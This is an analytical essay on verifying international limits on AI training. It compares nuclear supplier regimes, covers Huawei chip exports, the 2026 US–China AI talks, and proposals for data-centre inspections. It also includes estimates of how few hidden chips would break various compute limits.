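Nuclear exporters accepted limits on their customers more easily than limits on themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines of the 1970s applied only to exports to countries without nuclear weapons. In 1975 British officials wanted to ensure that the rules would not affect Britain's status as a nuclear weapon state. When the group discussed dual-use controls in the early 1990s, the British defence ministry worried that the controls would make it harder to buy parts for British weapons. Stewart found that at least some other nuclear weapon states also tried to protect their programmes.

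A French company that refused to sell a reprocessing plant lost that sale, but its product stayed the same for every other customer. A chip rule would require Nvidia to put a location feature into chips for honest buyers too, and some might see it as a defect. Common rules would remove that disadvantage only if all the major producers accepted them. If Huawei stayed outside, it could advertise chips without the feature, so the kind of rule that suits the NSG's members could help an outsider sell chips.

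China could remove that selling point by requiring Huawei to include a location check, using a Chinese design and a published standard, in every Ascend it exports. It would not have to put mechanisms in the chips it uses at home. The requirement would affect few sales in 2026, because Huawei exports so few chips. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1974, when it had not yet become a major nuclear exporter. More sales would be affected as Huawei found customers abroad, which is a reason to seek an agreement on exports early. If Huawei made 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 and exported a quarter, the requirement would cover 3 to 4.5 million H100e.

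Such an agreement would stop a buyer in Egypt or Malaysia from avoiding location checks by choosing Huawei. It would not limit AI training in China or the United States, because both countries would exclude their domestic chips. The nuclear and missile regimes are little help with that problem, since they control members' exports but do not limit the weapons that their most powerful members build for themselves.

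## The US–China AI dialogue and one-sided chip rules as a step towards an agreement

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but they did not agree to limit chips or AI training. If they ever negotiate a limit, American rules on Western-designed chips could help by producing tested technology and a partial record of where the chips are. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would help only a little, because they are meant to keep chips out of China and would give Beijing no information about chips in the United States. Inspectors would also need other ways to find Huawei's Ascend chips, and a few hundred hidden ones could be enough to break a strict limit.

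### What the two governments announced

The dialogue came out of trade negotiations. Officials met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi Jinping's summit with President Trump, and put Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the AI talks. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had already held a first round and would hold another by the end of November.

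The White House described the results in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that name, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports. The American side described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, but the Chinese ministry said the first had taken place in September.

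The United States and China disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The United States might therefore reject an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear material, though the two countries could still inspect each other directly.

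Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, set out an agenda based partly on conversations with people on the Chinese negotiating side. That agenda included how to grade AI risks, when to report an escaped model, and how to involve other countries. The post also called for consequences if a government failed to report an incident. Neither agenda included chips or a way for either country to check what the other was training.

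### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's official summary, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. On 20 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. Trump told reporters that they would adopt some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

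Neither government put the military understanding into a written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Chip mechanisms would be little use for monitoring it, because a chip might prove which model it ran but not whether an officer had thought about the model's advice before approving a strike.

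It is unclear whether the formal exchange due by the end of November took place. The Taiwanese *United Daily News* dated it 27 November, but The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) placed the new dialogue in Shenzhen, so Washington may have counted the talks around the summit there as the exchange. There is no sign that either meeting dealt with verification.

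Experts had not expected much more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The incident channel could still help prepare for an agreement. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. He thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. Neither country could check whether the other had reported everything, but both would have engineers who knew whom to call, and any inspection scheme would also need such people.

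### Limiting chips that have no governance features

Under the main proposals for a verified agreement, governments would declare their large data centres, let inspectors in, and search for sites the other side had left out. The proposals do not depend on Huawei putting American-style features into its chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart accept that many of the best technical checks are not ready, but argue that physical access can often replace them. An inspector inside a data centre can count Huawei's Ascend chips as easily as Nvidia's. To find undeclared sites, a government could compare declarations with sales records, check satellite images for large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and look for unexplained electricity use.

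*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of checks, so that a cheater would have to get past several of them. Only one layer uses features built into the chips. Two others use devices that inspectors attach to the machines, namely network taps and sensors for physical signals such as power draw. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. In principle, the attached devices could monitor a Huawei Ascend chip even if Huawei hadn't designed it to be monitored, but inspectors would have to find the chip first. To detect hidden chips, the verifier would have to depend mostly on people disclosing them. Baker and colleagues considered projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so their layers might not catch one that uses a few hundred.

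The strictest of these plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared and monitored site, regardless of who designed its chips. Members would also monitor chip production so that fewer new chips could go missing before being counted.

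All of these plans would require Beijing to open its data centres. American rules for Nvidia chips cannot substitute for that, no matter how many allies adopt them. The supplier regimes for nuclear and missile technology could grow one exporter at a time, but an agreement to limit training would fail if it started without China.

### How few chips would break a limit

At 30 percent of its theoretical speed, an H100 performs about

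10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

A run of 10²⁴ operations therefore takes about 39,000 H100-days, which is 430 chips for 90 days or 1,000 chips for 39 days. The table shows how much hidden computing power would be needed to break limits of different sizes in 90 days, and compares it with the 880,000 H100e of Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The last column assumes 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, including servers and cooling.

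| Limit on a training run | Hidden H100e needed for 90 days | Share of 2026 Ascend output | Time Huawei needs to make them | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's draft) | 430 | 0.05% | 4 hours | 0.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations (EU threshold for presuming systemic risk) | 4,300 | 0.5% | 2 days | 6 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations (largest published run as of September 2025) | 215,000 | 24% | 3 months | 320 megawatts |

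Huawei's Ascend chips are worse at training than the table assumes. If they reached only 15 percent of their theoretical speed, a cheater would need twice as many, or 860 H100e, which is still only about eight hours of Huawei's output.

Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a breach of the highest limit. A hidden site drawing 320 megawatts would use almost a quarter as much power as all of Malaysia's data centres, and a site using Ascend chips would probably need more because they are less efficient. Electricity monitoring would be nearly useless at MIRI's limit, because an ordinary factory or large office building can draw 0.6 megawatts.

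These numbers also show why MIRI would require monitoring of such small clusters. Sixteen H100s would need more than six and a half years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster below the threshold poses little threat by itself. But the rule would also have to apply in third countries, because the data centres that Huawei offered Egypt, with the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, could exceed MIRI's limit in 39 days.

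A national chip count could rule out a breach by itself only if it were extremely accurate. If China had 2.8 million H100e, ChinaTalk's central estimate, inspectors who could count them to within 5 percent could still miss 140,000. If Chinese officials put them all in one cluster, they could exceed the highest limit in about 138 days, the EU-sized one in under three days, and MIRI's in about seven hours. An agreement with a low limit would therefore have to rely much more on whistleblowers and intelligence than on counting chips.

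The same uncertainty should worry Beijing even more. American data centres probably held around 40 million H100e by the end of 2026, and one percent of that could exceed the highest limit in 48 days. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to demand a count of American chips before discussing Ascend chips.

A higher limit is easier to verify, but it allows more powerful models. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit to maintain the same protection. With each reduction, a developer could exceed the limit using fewer hidden chips.

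### What Washington could gain by going first

The most practical benefit of governing Western chips first is experience that could inform a treaty. As more data centres install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, its operators will learn how often honest customers' chips stop reporting because of a power cut, a network fault or a software update. Diplomats would need that information. If 1 percent of chips stopped reporting on an ordinary day, a treaty that treated every such case as a violation would produce constant accusations. However, tests of a location check would not show whether attestation can detect secret training.

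Washington would also have a better count of chips abroad, and American officials could share some of the Commerce Department's records during negotiations. But those records would leave out the chips in the United States, which matter most to Beijing.

Another argument is that China would take a proposed limit more seriously if American developers already lived under one. Chinese officials can reasonably suspect that Washington wants to restrain only China. The day he announced the military understanding, Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race. A compulsory limit at home would burden the United States enough to count as evidence of different intentions, whereas a location check on other countries' chips would not.

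Washington could also use governed chips as part of a trade, letting China buy advanced Nvidia chips if they stayed in declared data centres with monitors that both governments trusted. Beijing would get computing power it wants, and American inspectors would get their first access to Chinese sites. According to Head Topics, Trump has suggested that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If he plans to allow those sales anyway, he could ask for access in return. The drawback is that the chips would make Chinese developers stronger even if they kept every promise.

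### Why going first could backfire

Chinese officials may see the same mechanism very differently. China's internet regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia in 2025. The Chip Security Act would require such tracking. An American company would collect the data, and American officials would use it to stop Chinese firms from getting chips. If American negotiators later presented the same check as a neutral way to verify a treaty, their Chinese counterparts would have little reason to believe them. A record of where a rival's data centres are could also help military planners choose targets.

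The timing of American measures can add to the suspicion. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the November rule only days before the presidents met to discuss AI. China can also apply pressure. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If every AI proposal comes with a new export control, Chinese officials will probably treat safety talks as part of the trade fight.

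The other worry is about bargaining. If Congress limited American training runs without asking for anything in return, China would get much of the safety benefit, and its negotiators could demand a further concession before accepting any limit themselves. This is the best objection to moving first, but it applies to limits on training, not to the technology for checking them. The United States can build and test a monitor without conceding anything, since it can still decide later what to monitor and what to ask for.

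Congress could also make an actual limit conditional, for example by capping training for six months and letting the cap lapse unless China accepted equivalent rules and inspections. American negotiators could then offer to extend the cap. The offer would matter to Beijing only if it believed that American developers would otherwise speed up, which is easy to believe given Trump's opposition to a slowdown. But six months would use up most of the American lead in models, so a president who valued that lead would want a shorter cap.

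### Features that both sides could inspect

Whether a mechanism helps a later agreement depends mostly on who has to trust it. When a location check is used for export control, only Washington has to trust it. Nvidia can design the check, hold the keys and receive the results, and the person most likely to try to defeat it is a smuggler with limited money. Under a treaty, both governments would have to trust the same results, and the likely cheater would be a state with its own chip engineers and factories, and with physical control of the hardware for years.

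An American feature could be partly adapted. Nvidia could publish the design, both governments could share control of the signing keys, and the chip could report only whether it had kept to the agreed limit. But inspectors would still have to trust a complex chip designed by the other side. The attached devices Baker and colleagues describe would reduce this problem, since a power sensor or network tap can be much simpler than the chip it monitors.

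Governments could also check these devices by taking some of them apart. Suppose one side supplied a large batch and had tampered with 5 percent of them. If the other side chose 60 at random and dismantled them, the chance of finding at least one bad device would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

This works only if the engineers can recognize tampering, which is another reason to prefer simple devices. It also does nothing about chips in buildings the inspectors have not found.

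A government that wanted its early efforts to help with a treaty would therefore spend less on location checks and more on monitors that fit any chip. American engineers could install some on a test cluster of older H100s with no secret models on it, try to hide a training run, and invite Chinese engineers to look for it. China could do the same with Ascend chips. Bessent already wants to exchange methods for testing models, so a joint test of monitors would not be a huge step. But the test would teach each country's engineers how to cheat as well as how to catch cheating, so both governments would probably want to begin with equipment they were willing to let the other side study.
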